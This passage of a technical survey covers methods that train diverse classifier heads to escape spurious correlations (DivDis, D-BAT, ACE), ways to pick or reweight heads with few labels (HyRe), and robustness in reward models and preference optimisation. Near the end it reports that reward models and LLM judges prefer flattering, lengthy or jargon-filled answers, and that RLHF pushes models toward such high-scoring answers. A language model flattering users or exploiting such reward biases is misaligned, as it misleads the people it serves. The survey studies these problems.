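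Lee and colleagues also use the term "mix ratio", but for the training set. Their ratio ranges from 0 (complete correlation) to 1 (no correlation), and a ratio of 1 corresponds to a disagreement rate of 0.5.

Suppose first that all the unlabelled points lie in the upper right and lower left quadrants, so the disagreement rate is 1. The D-BAT penalty is lowest when the second line classifies every one of these points differently from the horizontal line. The vertical line does this and also fits the labelled points, so D-BAT finds the intended rule.

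DivDis requires independence, which here means disagreeing with the horizontal line on exactly half of the unlabelled points. The only line that does this and fits the labelled data is the diagonal. It runs through the middle of the two unlabelled quadrants and misclassifies half of the points there.

If the unlabelled points are instead spread evenly over all four quadrants, the rate is 0.5. The vertical line then contradicts the horizontal one on half of them, and DivDis finds the intended rule. D-BAT still favours contradiction on every point, which only the horizontal line with its answers swapped achieves, and that hypothesis gets every labelled point wrong. In theory D-BAT chooses it whatever the value of $\alpha$, because the penalty for a single confident agreement is infinite. In practice D-BAT chooses it when $\alpha$ is large enough.

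Between these two cases, the DivDis line turns steadily. At a disagreement rate $d$ between 0.5 and 1, its angle to the horizontal is

$$\beta = 90^\circ-\arctan\!\Big(2-\frac{1}{d}\Big)$$

This gives 45 degrees at a rate of 1, about 56 degrees at 0.75, and 90 degrees at 0.5, which is the intended rule. At 0.75, the DivDis line still misclassifies a third of the points in the upper right and lower left quadrants. Benoit and colleagues trained linear classifiers on such data and found the behaviour the theory predicts. When they replaced the line with a small neural network, each loss again recovered the intended rule only at the rate best suited to it.

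To compare the losses directly, they trained DivDis one hypothesis at a time, as in D-BAT. When they trained both heads together, as Lee and colleagues do, DivDis still found both the horizontal and vertical rules at a rate of 0.5 and missed the intended rule at a rate of 1.

The example also helps explain the argument about mutual information, in which each team used the disagreement rate that suits its own method. Lee and colleagues illustrated DivDis with unlabelled points in all four quadrants. Pagliardini and colleagues reran the comparison with unlabelled points in only two, and reported that mutual information selects the wrong, diagonal line.

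### The same test with photographs

Benoit and colleagues then varied the disagreement rate on images that joined a digit to a car or truck, with the vehicle as the intended feature. D-BAT again did best at a rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values. Both methods fell to chance near a rate of zero, as any method of this kind must when the two rules no longer differ on any of the unlabelled images. Adjusting the weight of the diversity penalty separately for each rate did not remove the pattern.

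The drop was much smaller on photos of faces, where hair colour was the intended feature and gender the spurious one. D-BAT scored 84.6 per cent at a rate of 1 and 82.8 at 0.5, while DivDis scored 84.8 and 86.1. Each method did better at the rate predicted to suit it, but by less than two points. Both lost about ten points or more when the rate was zero. The 30-point drop is therefore the worst case on an artificial dataset. For the faces, having some disambiguating photos among the unlabelled ones mattered more than having the ideal share.

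In all these experiments, Benoit and colleagues assumed that selection would always pick the most accurate of the trained hypotheses. The failures therefore came from the hypotheses themselves, and more labels at the selection stage would not have helped.

### Disagreement needs a good inductive bias

Two hypotheses can disagree in a vast number of ways, most of them useless. Benoit and colleagues proved that even a very large and diverse collection may contain no hypothesis that does better than guessing. For example, if each of two new photos has two possible labels, there are three wrong ways to label the pair. No two of these agree on more than one photo, and none gets more than one right. For 1,024 new photos, a construction from coding theory gives 2,047 hypotheses, where any two agree on at most half of the photos and none is right on more than half.

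Training doesn't usually produce models that fit the same data and yet disagree, because a network learns some hypotheses much more easily than others. Benoit and colleagues found that the hypotheses from DivDis and D-BAT still matched the network's inductive bias, even though the extra loss that encourages disagreement could have prevented this. Pagliardini and colleagues describe their aim as finding the best of the few simplest hypotheses. An ordinary network learns only the simplest, so diversification should help when the intended rule is the second or third simplest.

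Which rules are simple depends on the network, so the methods should be sensitive to its architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-CC and on Office-Home, which contains pictures of 65 kinds of household and office items in different visual styles. The second-best network scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo collection commonly used to compare vision models, poorly predicted which network would do best. One network that ranked third on ImageNet failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

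The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues constructed two spurious rules, one easy for a plain fully connected network and the other easy for a convolutional one. Both rules agreed with the intended rule on every training image. On the unlabelled images, one spurious rule always contradicted the intended rule, and the other contradicted it half the time. The table shows D-BAT's accuracy in per cent.

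| Rule that always contradicts the intended one | Plain network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| The one easy for the plain network | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| The one easy for the convolutional network | 55.4 | 77.0 |

D-BAT trains a second model to disagree with whatever the first has learned. The relevant rate is therefore how often the intended rule and the first model's rule conflict on the new photos, which depends on the architecture. If the first model had learned to go by a photo's brightness, measuring only how often animal and background conflict would give the wrong rate.

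Training more hypotheses did not make up for a poor choice of network. Benoit and colleagues trained up to five with the second-best networks and found no meaningful gain. On Waterbirds-CC, worst-group accuracy stayed at 57.1 per cent with D-BAT and varied between 48.4 and 51.7 per cent with DivDis. DivDis got worse when they used as many as 64 heads.

More heads can help when there are more features to find. Lee and colleagues built collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. Using four heads instead of two raised the best head's accuracy from 66.5 to 75.1 per cent on house numbers, from 62.5 to 66.1 on clothing, and from 51.5 to 53.4 on vehicles and animals. The last figure is close to chance, so four heads did not find all four features. Extra heads seem to help with additional features the network can learn fairly easily, but not with features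 it hardly learns at all.

### ACE: disagreement on a chosen share

Both DivDis and D-BAT have a fixed disagreement rate built into the loss. Daniels and colleagues replace it with a minimum that the user sets. Their method is ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, and it amplifies the small differences that already exist between the heads of an ordinary network. For two heads, a training step works like this:

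1. Train both heads on a batch of labelled photos as usual.
2. For each unlabelled photo, multiply head 1's probability of "cow" by head 2's probability of "camel". Do the same with the answers exchanged.
3. Select the $k$ photos with the highest value of the first product, and the $k$ photos with the highest value of the second.
4. Treat the opposing answers on these photos as if they were correct labels, and train each head towards its own answer.

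With $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the two selected sets, the extra loss is

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_1}\log\big(p_1(\text{cow})\,p_2(\text{camel})\big)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_2}\log\big(p_1(\text{camel})\,p_2(\text{cow})\big)$$

The minimum disagreement rate determines $k$. In a batch of 64 unlabelled photos, the selection takes three photos of each kind if the minimum is 0.1, and 16 of each if it is 0.5. The other unlabelled photos don't affect this loss, so the heads can still agree on cows on grass. The minimum starts at zero and rises gradually during training, so that the heads first disagree on a few clear cases.

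Training towards firm answers also pushes the boundary between "cow" and "camel" into the gaps between dense clusters of photos. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in such gaps. If so, the heads should learn separate concepts instead of blends like the diagonal line in the square.

### Why a minimum is enough

Suppose 100 of 1,000 unlabelled photos show a conflict between animal and background, 50 of each kind. With a minimum of 0.1, ACE selects 50 photos of each kind. A pair of heads that perfectly learned the animal rule and the background rule would fill both selections with real conflicts and have zero loss. The same pair would have zero loss if there were 500 conflicts, since ACE would still select only 100 photos.

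Under D-BAT, the correct pair of rules has the lowest possible loss only if the two rules disagree on all 1,000 photos. Under DivDis, their answers must instead be independent, which means disagreeing on about 500 photos if each rule labels half of them "cow". If the rules label shares $a$ and $b$ of the photos "cow", independence requires a disagreement rate of $a(1-b)+(1-a)b$. The best rate for DivDis is therefore not always 0.5, and in one version of the hair and gender data it was 0.75.

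Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct pair has the lowest possible loss under ACE exactly when the minimum the user sets for each kind of conflict is no higher than its true rate. If the user sets 0.5 when the true rate is 0.1, the loss penalizes the correct pair for agreeing on 400 photos whose animal and background point to the same answer.

Daniels and colleagues point out that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for finding the right pair. Ordinary training also meets it, because the correct pair has the lowest loss on the labelled data, but a pair of identical background heads has an equally low loss. Setting the minimum far below the true rate is safe in the theorem's sense, but it does little to make the heads disagree on the remaining conflicts.

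The two kinds of conflict can also differ greatly in frequency. In the hair and gender data with a total conflict rate of 0.5, dark-haired women made up 49 per cent of the unlabelled photos and blond men only 1 per cent. Equal quotas of 25 per cent would add up to the right total but violate the condition for blond men. For such datasets, Daniels and colleagues select the most likely conflicts of either kind from a single pool. They found that the choice between separate and pooled quotas significantly affects accuracy, so the user needs some idea of how common each kind is, as well as the total. A user who knows that only one kind of conflict occurs can build this into the loss, as Daniels and colleagues did when applying ACE to faked measurements.

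### ACE against DivDis and D-BAT

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlations: points in four clusters, digits joined to clothing, digits joined to vehicles, and versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They set the disagreement rate in the unlabelled data to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and ran each combination three times. They scored each method by how much it improved accuracy on both rules over ordinary training, so on Waterbirds a method had to learn to classify the background as well as the bird. They used true test labels to match heads to rules, so this comparison, like that of Benoit and colleagues, excludes selection errors.

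ACE with a minimum of 0.1 did best at a rate of 0.1 and became less accurate as the rate rose. With a minimum of 0.5, ACE beat the other methods at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, in line with the theory. D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every rate, which Daniels and colleagues attribute to datasets in which neither rule is much simpler than the other. On such data, the first D-BAT model may learn a blend of the two rules, and training the next model to disagree with that blend doesn't isolate either rule.

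ACE therefore still depends on the disagreement rate, but it requires only a minimum for that rate instead of an exact value. It works best when the minimum is at or slightly below the actual rate. No single setting was best over the whole range.

A further test used the original Waterbirds data, in which the correlation is incomplete. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For the last column, Daniels and colleagues trained one head on bird labels and the other on background labels.

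| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group | Worst group with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 | 50.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| ACE, minimum 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 54.3 |
| ACE, minimum 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 | 75.6 |

ACE's clearest advantage over DivDis is in the background column, where it scores almost 18 points higher. Its second head has learned a rule that tracks the background much more closely. In bird classification, ACE leads by about three points on the worst group, but the DivDis result varied by about eight points between runs.

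All these figures are well below the roughly 90 per cent that group DRO and last-layer retraining reached on the same benchmark with group labels. Those methods are the better choice when the training set contains exceptions and someone can mark them. DivDis also did much better in Lee and colleagues' own experiments, reaching 85.6 per cent when they tuned it for the worst group and 81.0 per cent when they tuned it for average accuracy.

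Tuning probably explains part of this difference, since Daniels and colleagues chose settings without any labels from the target data. For ACE, they used the total loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data, which tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, this loss predicted test accuracy well only when the disagreement rate suited the method. Lee and colleagues had reported that accuracy on held-out training data was enough for tuning DivDis, but their evidence came from data with exceptions to the correlation. When the correlation was complete, Daniels and colleagues found no relation between the loss on held-out training data and DivDis's test accuracy.

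### Setting the minimum

Daniels and colleagues list sensitivity to the minimum disagreement rate as a main limitation of ACE, and the user usually doesn't know the true rate. They suggest training with a range of minimums and picking the highest one before the loss on held-out data rises. The loss stays low while the minimum is below the true rate, because the heads can satisfy it with real conflicts, and should rise once the minimum exceeds the true rate.

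This gave a very strong signal on the artificial image sets and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. But someone still has to decide how large a rise counts, and Daniels and colleagues chose their threshold knowing the true rates and the test results. They call the threshold ad hoc and say the procedure takes many training runs.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) develops a version of D-BAT that needs no separate unlabelled set. This would save the work of collecting new photos, but the inputs on which the models disagree must then come from the training set, which contains no cows on sand if the correlation is complete.

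### Disagreement over the wrong feature

The other limitation that Daniels and colleagues name is that heads may disagree because of something irrelevant. Suppose the unlabelled photos come from a new camera that adds a slight blue tint. One head could learn the background rule, and the other could learn to follow that rule on photos without the tint and reverse it on photos with the tint. Both would fit the training set perfectly and disagree on every new photo, although neither would have learned anything about animals.

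Pagliardini and colleagues describe the same weakness in D-BAT. The penalty encourages a network to tell new images from old ones if that is easier than learning a second useful feature. They found that large networks needed a much smaller $\alpha$ than small ones, and they attribute this to large networks being better at finding such shortcuts. Their values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 down to a millionth.

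ACE is less vulnerable in one respect. It demands disagreement on only some of the new photos, so reversing every answer brings no extra reward. But the heads can still disagree on the wrong photos. Daniels and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that makes the network's internal features similar for old and new data, which would hide cues such as the tint, but they have not tested it with ACE. Without a safeguard like this, the candidates may be a background classifier and a camera-tint classifier, and labelling a few cows on sand would only select the better of two bad options.

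## How few labelled examples are enough to choose?

Suppose diversification has worked, so that one head classifies by animal and the other by background. Someone still has to find out which head follows the intended rule, a step that neither Benoit and colleagues nor Daniels and colleagues included in their comparisons. Both heads fit the training photos, so choosing between them requires new information, usually labels. The number of labels needed depends on which inputs people label.

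### Where to spend the labels

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose among the heads that DivDis produces. In active querying, a program ranks the unlabelled photos by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the top few, and the program selects the head with the most correct answers. Random querying uses randomly chosen photos instead. The third way is to inspect the heads with a method such as Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer.

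On images that joined a digit to a vehicle, Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. Someone who knew that the vehicle mattered could therefore pick the right head from a single training image. Looking at the highlights would help less with features that occupy the same part of the image, such as an animal's shape and fur.

If all three methods pick the same head, the final accuracy is the same and only the effort differs. Random querying lets people label the photos before anyone has trained the heads, but it wastes labels when the heads rarely disagree. At a disagreement rate of 10 per cent, 50 random labels yield about 5 disambiguating examples. The other 45 don't help because the two heads give the same answer on them. Active querying could get five disambiguating examples from five labels. At a disagreement rate of 1 per cent, random querying would need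 about 500 labels to get the same five.

### A bound on the number of random labels

Lee and colleagues also derive a number of random labels that is always enough. Suppose there are $N$ heads, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the true error rates of the best head and the second best. The argument has four steps:

1. Measure each head's error rate on $m$ random labelled inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one head's measured rate is off by more than $\Delta/2$ is at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$.
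2. The chance that this happens to at least one of the $N$ heads is at most $N$ times as large, or $2Ne^{-m\Delta^2/2}$.
3. If it happens to none of them, the best head also has the best measured error rate, so the choice is correct.
4. Set the chance in the second step equal to the risk $\delta$ that one is willing to take, and solve for $m$.

The result is

$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

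Choosing between two heads with a 5 per cent risk of error takes 36 labels if the gap between them is 50 percentage points, and 877 if it is 10 points. With 100 heads, the numbers rise to 67 and 1,659. Going from 2 heads to 100 less than doubles the number of labels needed, while shrinking the gap to a fifth of its size multiplies it by about 25. A mistake is less serious when the gap is small, because the second-best head is then nearly as good as the best.

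The bound can be much higher than necessary because it ignores that all the heads are tested on the same photos. Suppose the animal head is always right and the background head differs from it on 10 per cent of photos. Their accuracies differ by 10 points, so the bound gives 877 labels. But one labelled photo on which they disagree is enough to show which head is right, and 29 random photos have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

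### Four labels against 128

Lee and colleagues compared the label efficiency of DivDis with that of two fine-tuning methods, using versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with a complete correlation in the training data. The fine-tuning methods received between 4 and 128 labelled examples from the target data. One added the examples to the training set and trained as usual. The other was Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, with the examples balanced across groups. DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both methods with 128. Even when the examples to label were chosen at random, DivDis needed far fewer labels than either method.

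DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two rules it has already learned, whereas the other methods must learn the rule from the labels. It also had the advantage of training beforehand on a large set of unlabelled target photos, which the label counts don't include.

Most of these experiments used a default of 16 actively chosen labels to select between two heads. On the images of digits and vehicles, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random selection required about 32. If the better head was right about 75 per cent of the time and the other head was right 50 per cent of the time, the bound would have been 141 labels.

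None of this helps if the candidates are too similar, as in an ordinary ensemble whose members all rely on the background.

### The most disputed inputs are not always the most useful

When there are many candidate models, labelling the inputs they disagree on most can be worse than labelling at random. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, compared ways of choosing the most accurate of up to 240 existing models on 26 tasks. For each method, they added up the gap in accuracy between the best model and the one the method picked, over the first 100 labels. Labelling the most disputed inputs gave a larger total gap than random labelling on 14 of the 26 tasks. One likely reason is that the weak models can disagree on an input where the two best models agree. Another is that models sometimes disagree because an input is blurred or wrongly labelled.

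Their own method, CODA, estimates how much each possible label would reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. With fewer than 25 labels, it found a model within one percentage point of the best on more than half of the tasks. But CODA starts by treating the models' combined answer as provisionally correct, so if most of the models rely on the background, it favours the background rule until enough labels contradict it. On one task with unbalanced classes, CODA also did about six times worse than random labelling, and at one point it selected a model that gave the same answer to everything.

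*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. Its method gives each model a weight that grows exponentially with its score on the labels so far. To choose the next question to label, it finds the one on which the models with substantial weight give the least similar answers. In tests on 23 datasets, it found the best model with up to 81.8 per cent fewer labels than the strongest alternative.

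### Weighting the heads

Choosing a single head from a large set after five labels is risky, because several heads may be tied or differ by one lucky guess. It is safer to keep all the heads and give more weight to those that do well. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called HyRe.

They attached 100 heads to a pretrained reward model with 2 billion parameters and trained them on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference data. The heads differ because each one includes a fixed random component, and no part of the loss rewards disagreement. Together they add 0.03 per cent to the number of parameters. To adapt the model to a particular user or task, HyRe runs it once on a few labelled preferences and computes each head's total loss $L_k$ on them. The weight of head $k$ is

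$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{-L_j}}$$

The adapted model's output is the weighted average of the heads' outputs, and nothing inside the network changes. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1, $L_k$ is the number of labelled preferences that head $k$ gets wrong, and each additional error divides that head's weight by $e$, or about 2.7, relative to the others.

Take two heads and five disambiguating labels. If the first head makes no errors and the second makes five, the weights are

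$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}} \approx 0.993 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{-5}}{1+e^{-5}} \approx 0.007$$

If one of the five labels is wrong, the first head has one apparent error and the second has four. This difference of three gives weights of 0.953 and 0.047. With two wrong labels the weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and with three the second head gets the larger weight. Labels on which the heads agree add the same loss to both and leave the weights unchanged. Fifty random labels that include these five would therefore give the same weights as the five alone, if the heads agree on the other 45.

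HyRe's factor of 2.7 is fairly cautious. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses an update of the same form, in which a correct answer multiplies a model's weight by $(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon$ relative to a wrong one, where $\epsilon$ is the assumed error rate of the best model. HyRe's factor corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 0.27. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the natural choice would be 0.1, which gives a factor of 9. Okanovic and colleagues found that such a large factor can give a few labels too much weight, and that assuming a higher error rate often worked better.

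The choice of loss matters for a similar reason. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, can grow without limit, so one mislabelled preference can push a good head's weight almost to zero. On DoNotAnswer, a test of whether a reward model favours refusing harmful requests, HyRe reached 71.3 per cent accuracy with ten labels when it counted errors and 62.3 per cent when it used cross-entropy.

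### Results on RewardBench

RewardBench is a suite of preference datasets covering chat, safety, reasoning and code. Lee, Williams and colleagues tested HyRe on it with three reward models. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two rows are upper limits, because the researchers used the test answers to find the best single head and the best weights.

| | Gemma 2B | Gemma2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
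|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 84.5 | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 84.5 | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| HyRe, 1 label per dataset | 85.3 | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe, 5 labels per dataset | 86.4 | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| HyRe, 10 labels per dataset | 87.2 | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Best single head | 88.6 | 91.8 | 96.4 |
| Best weights | 90.0 | 93.1 | 97.2 |

The bottom two rows show how much better the same heads could do with ideal selection. With five labels per dataset, HyRe beat all three original models, but it beat Gemma2 2B by only 0.1 points, and with one label it was 1.9 points behind that model. The comparison also favours HyRe, because the original models received no labels from the test datasets. Five labels for each of RewardBench's 27 datasets is 135 labels in total.

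Lee, Williams and colleagues report that HyRe improved reward-model accuracy by 20 per cent across 32 personalisation tasks. The tasks include explanations for readers at different levels of education, the preferences of ten invented people, and datasets from RewardBench. HyRe also helped to pick better summaries from a set of candidates. After 16 labels, its choices won 63.5 per cent of comparisons with randomly chosen summaries, against 61.4 per cent with equal weights. With one label the figure was 60.0 per cent, so here too a single label made the choices slightly worse.

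Active querying made little difference to HyRe. On RewardBench, random querying led by 85.3 per cent to 84.3 after one label, and the better of two active methods led by 89.8 per cent to 88.8 after 40. With 100 heads, almost any labelled preference is likely to separate some of them, so fewer random labels are wasted than with two heads.

Experiments on training reward models and language models, rather than choosing among heads, gave similar results. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that labelling the most uncertain preference pairs tends to lag early in reward-model training and catch up later. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs when training language models of up to 7 billion parameters, although it took about 20 times as long per round.

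### What reweighting cannot reach

HyRe can only combine rules that its heads have learned. The clearest evidence comes from two sets of human preferences that Anthropic collected, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The table shows the percentage accuracy on each.

| Model | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.0 | 52.2 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 66.3 | 50.9 |
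| HyRe with helpful labels | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| HyRe with harmless labels | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned on helpful data | 73.0 | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 32.1 | 73.3 |

With equal weights, the heads' accuracy on harmlessness was 50.9 per cent, little better than guessing. Reweighting raised it to 57.7 per cent, less than a third of the way to the 73.3 per cent that fine-tuning reached. Fine-tuning used a full training set, so some of the difference may come from the number of labels. But if no mixture of the heads ranks harmless answers well, more labels won't make reweighting accurate. Reweighting reduced accuracy on helpfulness much less than fine-tuning did. It lowered it by about 2 points, while fine-tuning on harmless data left it at 32.1 per cent.

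Weights that suit one purpose can be poor for another. When Lee, Williams and colleagues chose weights using only examples about answering harmless requests, accuracy on a mathematics dataset was 72.6 per cent. Replacing a tenth of the examples with mathematics raised it to 98.9 per cent. The labelled examples therefore have to include every kind of input on which the choice matters.

HyRe gave no meaningful gain on four datasets from WILDS, the collection of realistic distribution shifts. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 58.1 per cent with or without reweighting. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that the heads may not have learned the behaviour these four datasets require. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, HyRe raised accuracy from 71.5 to 75.2 per cent. It beat fine-tuning with 4 or 8 labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of labels grew.

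### One hypothesis or an average of many

HyRe is a compromise between picking one head and averaging them all equally. Dividing the losses by a small number before computing the weights makes it behave almost like picking one. In a test on ten RewardBench datasets, this version scored 92.9 per cent with either one label or twenty, while standard HyRe rose from 92.7 to 93.7. After twenty labels, standard HyRe still spread its weight over the equivalent of about 43 heads on average. Keeping several good heads was therefore better than picking one, even with enough labels to make a reasonable choice.

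Averaging can help even if every model relies on a spurious feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, give an example with dogs, cows and camels. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and its fur. In training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The test photo shows a brown dog on grass:

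| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When two models both recognise a digit's shape but make different mistakes about the rest, their average can be right even where each model is wrong. Lin and colleagues tested this on digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. In a test where most of these correlations were weakened, two separately trained networks scored 71.1 and 71.8 per cent, and averaging them raised the score to 78.6. With only one coloured patch, averaging gained little, because both networks learned the same spurious feature. Averaging can do harm when one model is much weaker than the other, and it helps less when one is much more confident.

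For averaging to correct two wrong models, as in the dog example, there must also be at least three possible answers. With only two, as when a reward model compares a pair of replies, the average of two models that favour the wrong answer also favours it. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, their average on a photo where they disagree favours the more confident head's answer. In that case, a few disambiguating labels are much more useful than averaging.

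## Do these methods work on preference data and reward models?

A reward model $r$ learns its scores from pairs of answers in which a rater marked one as better. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a language model to write answers that score highly.

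Many reward functions fit the same preferences. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, a reward model that scores length may fit almost as well as one that scores quality. This ambiguity is more dangerous in RLHF than in a photo classifier, because training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, and the model soon writes answers unlike any that the raters compared.

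To use the methods for image classifiers on preference data and reward models, researchers need counterparts for groups, environments and candidate hypotheses. In most work, the groups are populations of raters, the environments are sets of answers that a program separates during training, and the candidate hypotheses are independently trained reward models.

### What reward models learn besides quality

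Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to contain more of one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. A second rewrite removed the added feature, so that both answers in a pair carried the same traces of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The team compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose language models used as judges.

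The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases, and more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. People slightly disliked the added features (an average correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to choose answers with more of them (+0.36). *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists five style biases in reward models, including length and the number of paragraphs.

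Small imbalances in the training data may be part of the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the four reward models' training pairs. When only one of the two answers used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent. The reward models picked up these features even though the correlations had far more exceptions than the 5 per cent in Waterbirds.

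This test does not count a bias as an error if the raters share it. The reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5 per cent of pairs but disagreed with the majority of raters in only about 15 per cent, because people liked the structured answers too. A bias toward flattery was easier to detect in the language models acting as judges, because they chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

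### The worst-off group of raters

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the worst-group objective to direct preference optimisation, or DPO. DPO trains a language model $\pi$ on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It measures how much more the model has raised the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ than that of the rejected answer $y_l$, relative to a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

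$$h_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Ordinary DPO minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, where the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The group-robust version minimises the largest of the group averages:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_g}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\,h_\pi)\big]$$

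The training algorithm closely follows group DRO. The prompt also includes the group's name, so the model can learn to answer differently for each group.

In simulations with two groups, weighting the data by group size came closest to the robust method when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, weighting by size had no effect, while the robust method lowered the worst group's loss.

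To test the method on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The most popular option in a country was the preferred answer, and another option chosen at random was the rejected one. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with a variant of DPO that is less prone to overfitting. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the worst group than the ordinary version, and it narrowed the gap between countries. It gave the most weight to the two countries where the model had done worst before preference training.

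Protecting the worst group can raise the average loss, so they also propose a compromise. With $L_g$ for the loss of group $g$ and $\mu_g$ for fixed group weights, the model minimises

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi\,\max_g L_g$$

Suppose one model has losses of 0.2 and 0.7 on two equally weighted groups, and another has 0.5 on both. The first has a lower average loss (0.45 versus 0.5) but a higher maximum (0.7 versus 0.5), so the robust method selects the second only when $\chi$ exceeds 0.2. How to choose $\chi$ remains an open question. If the groups are equally large and equally hard, the robust method has no significant advantage.

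The groups in this experiment serve a different purpose from those in Waterbirds, where the small groups reveal that a model has learned a wrong rule. In the survey data, the correct answer for each country is whatever most respondents chose. If raters in all five countries rewarded flattery, a flattering model would have a low loss in every group, so its maximum loss would also be low. The method distributes satisfaction among raters without testing whether their approval is the right target.

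Later work has mostly refined the sharing among groups of raters. Max-min RLHF learns a reward model for each group and then trains for the group with the lowest reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that max-min RLHF performs poorly when that group is a minority. Their method also learns from traits that the groups' judgements have in common, and it raised the win rate by up to 20 per cent. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares each group's welfare with the most that group could get from any fixed random mixture of answers.

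Grouping the pairs by whether the longer or more flattering answer won would match Waterbirds more closely. The pairs in which that answer lost would correspond to the photos of waterbirds on land. Judging by the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, such exceptions are common for lists and jargon. As with group DRO on photos, someone must specify the feature first.

### Worst cases without named groups

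Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, need no group labels. They minimise the DPO loss $\ell$ under the worst distribution of preference data within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P_0$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{P}\big[\ell(\theta)\big]$$

They try two measures of distance. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the practical algorithm gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, which increases with the pair's loss. If $\tau$ is 0.5, a pair with a loss of 1.2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a pair with a loss of 0.2. If $\tau$ is 0.005, a value they used for their larger models, a difference of only 0.01 in loss gives the same ratio. With the Wasserstein distance, the algorithm adds a penalty for losses that change steeply when the input changes slightly.

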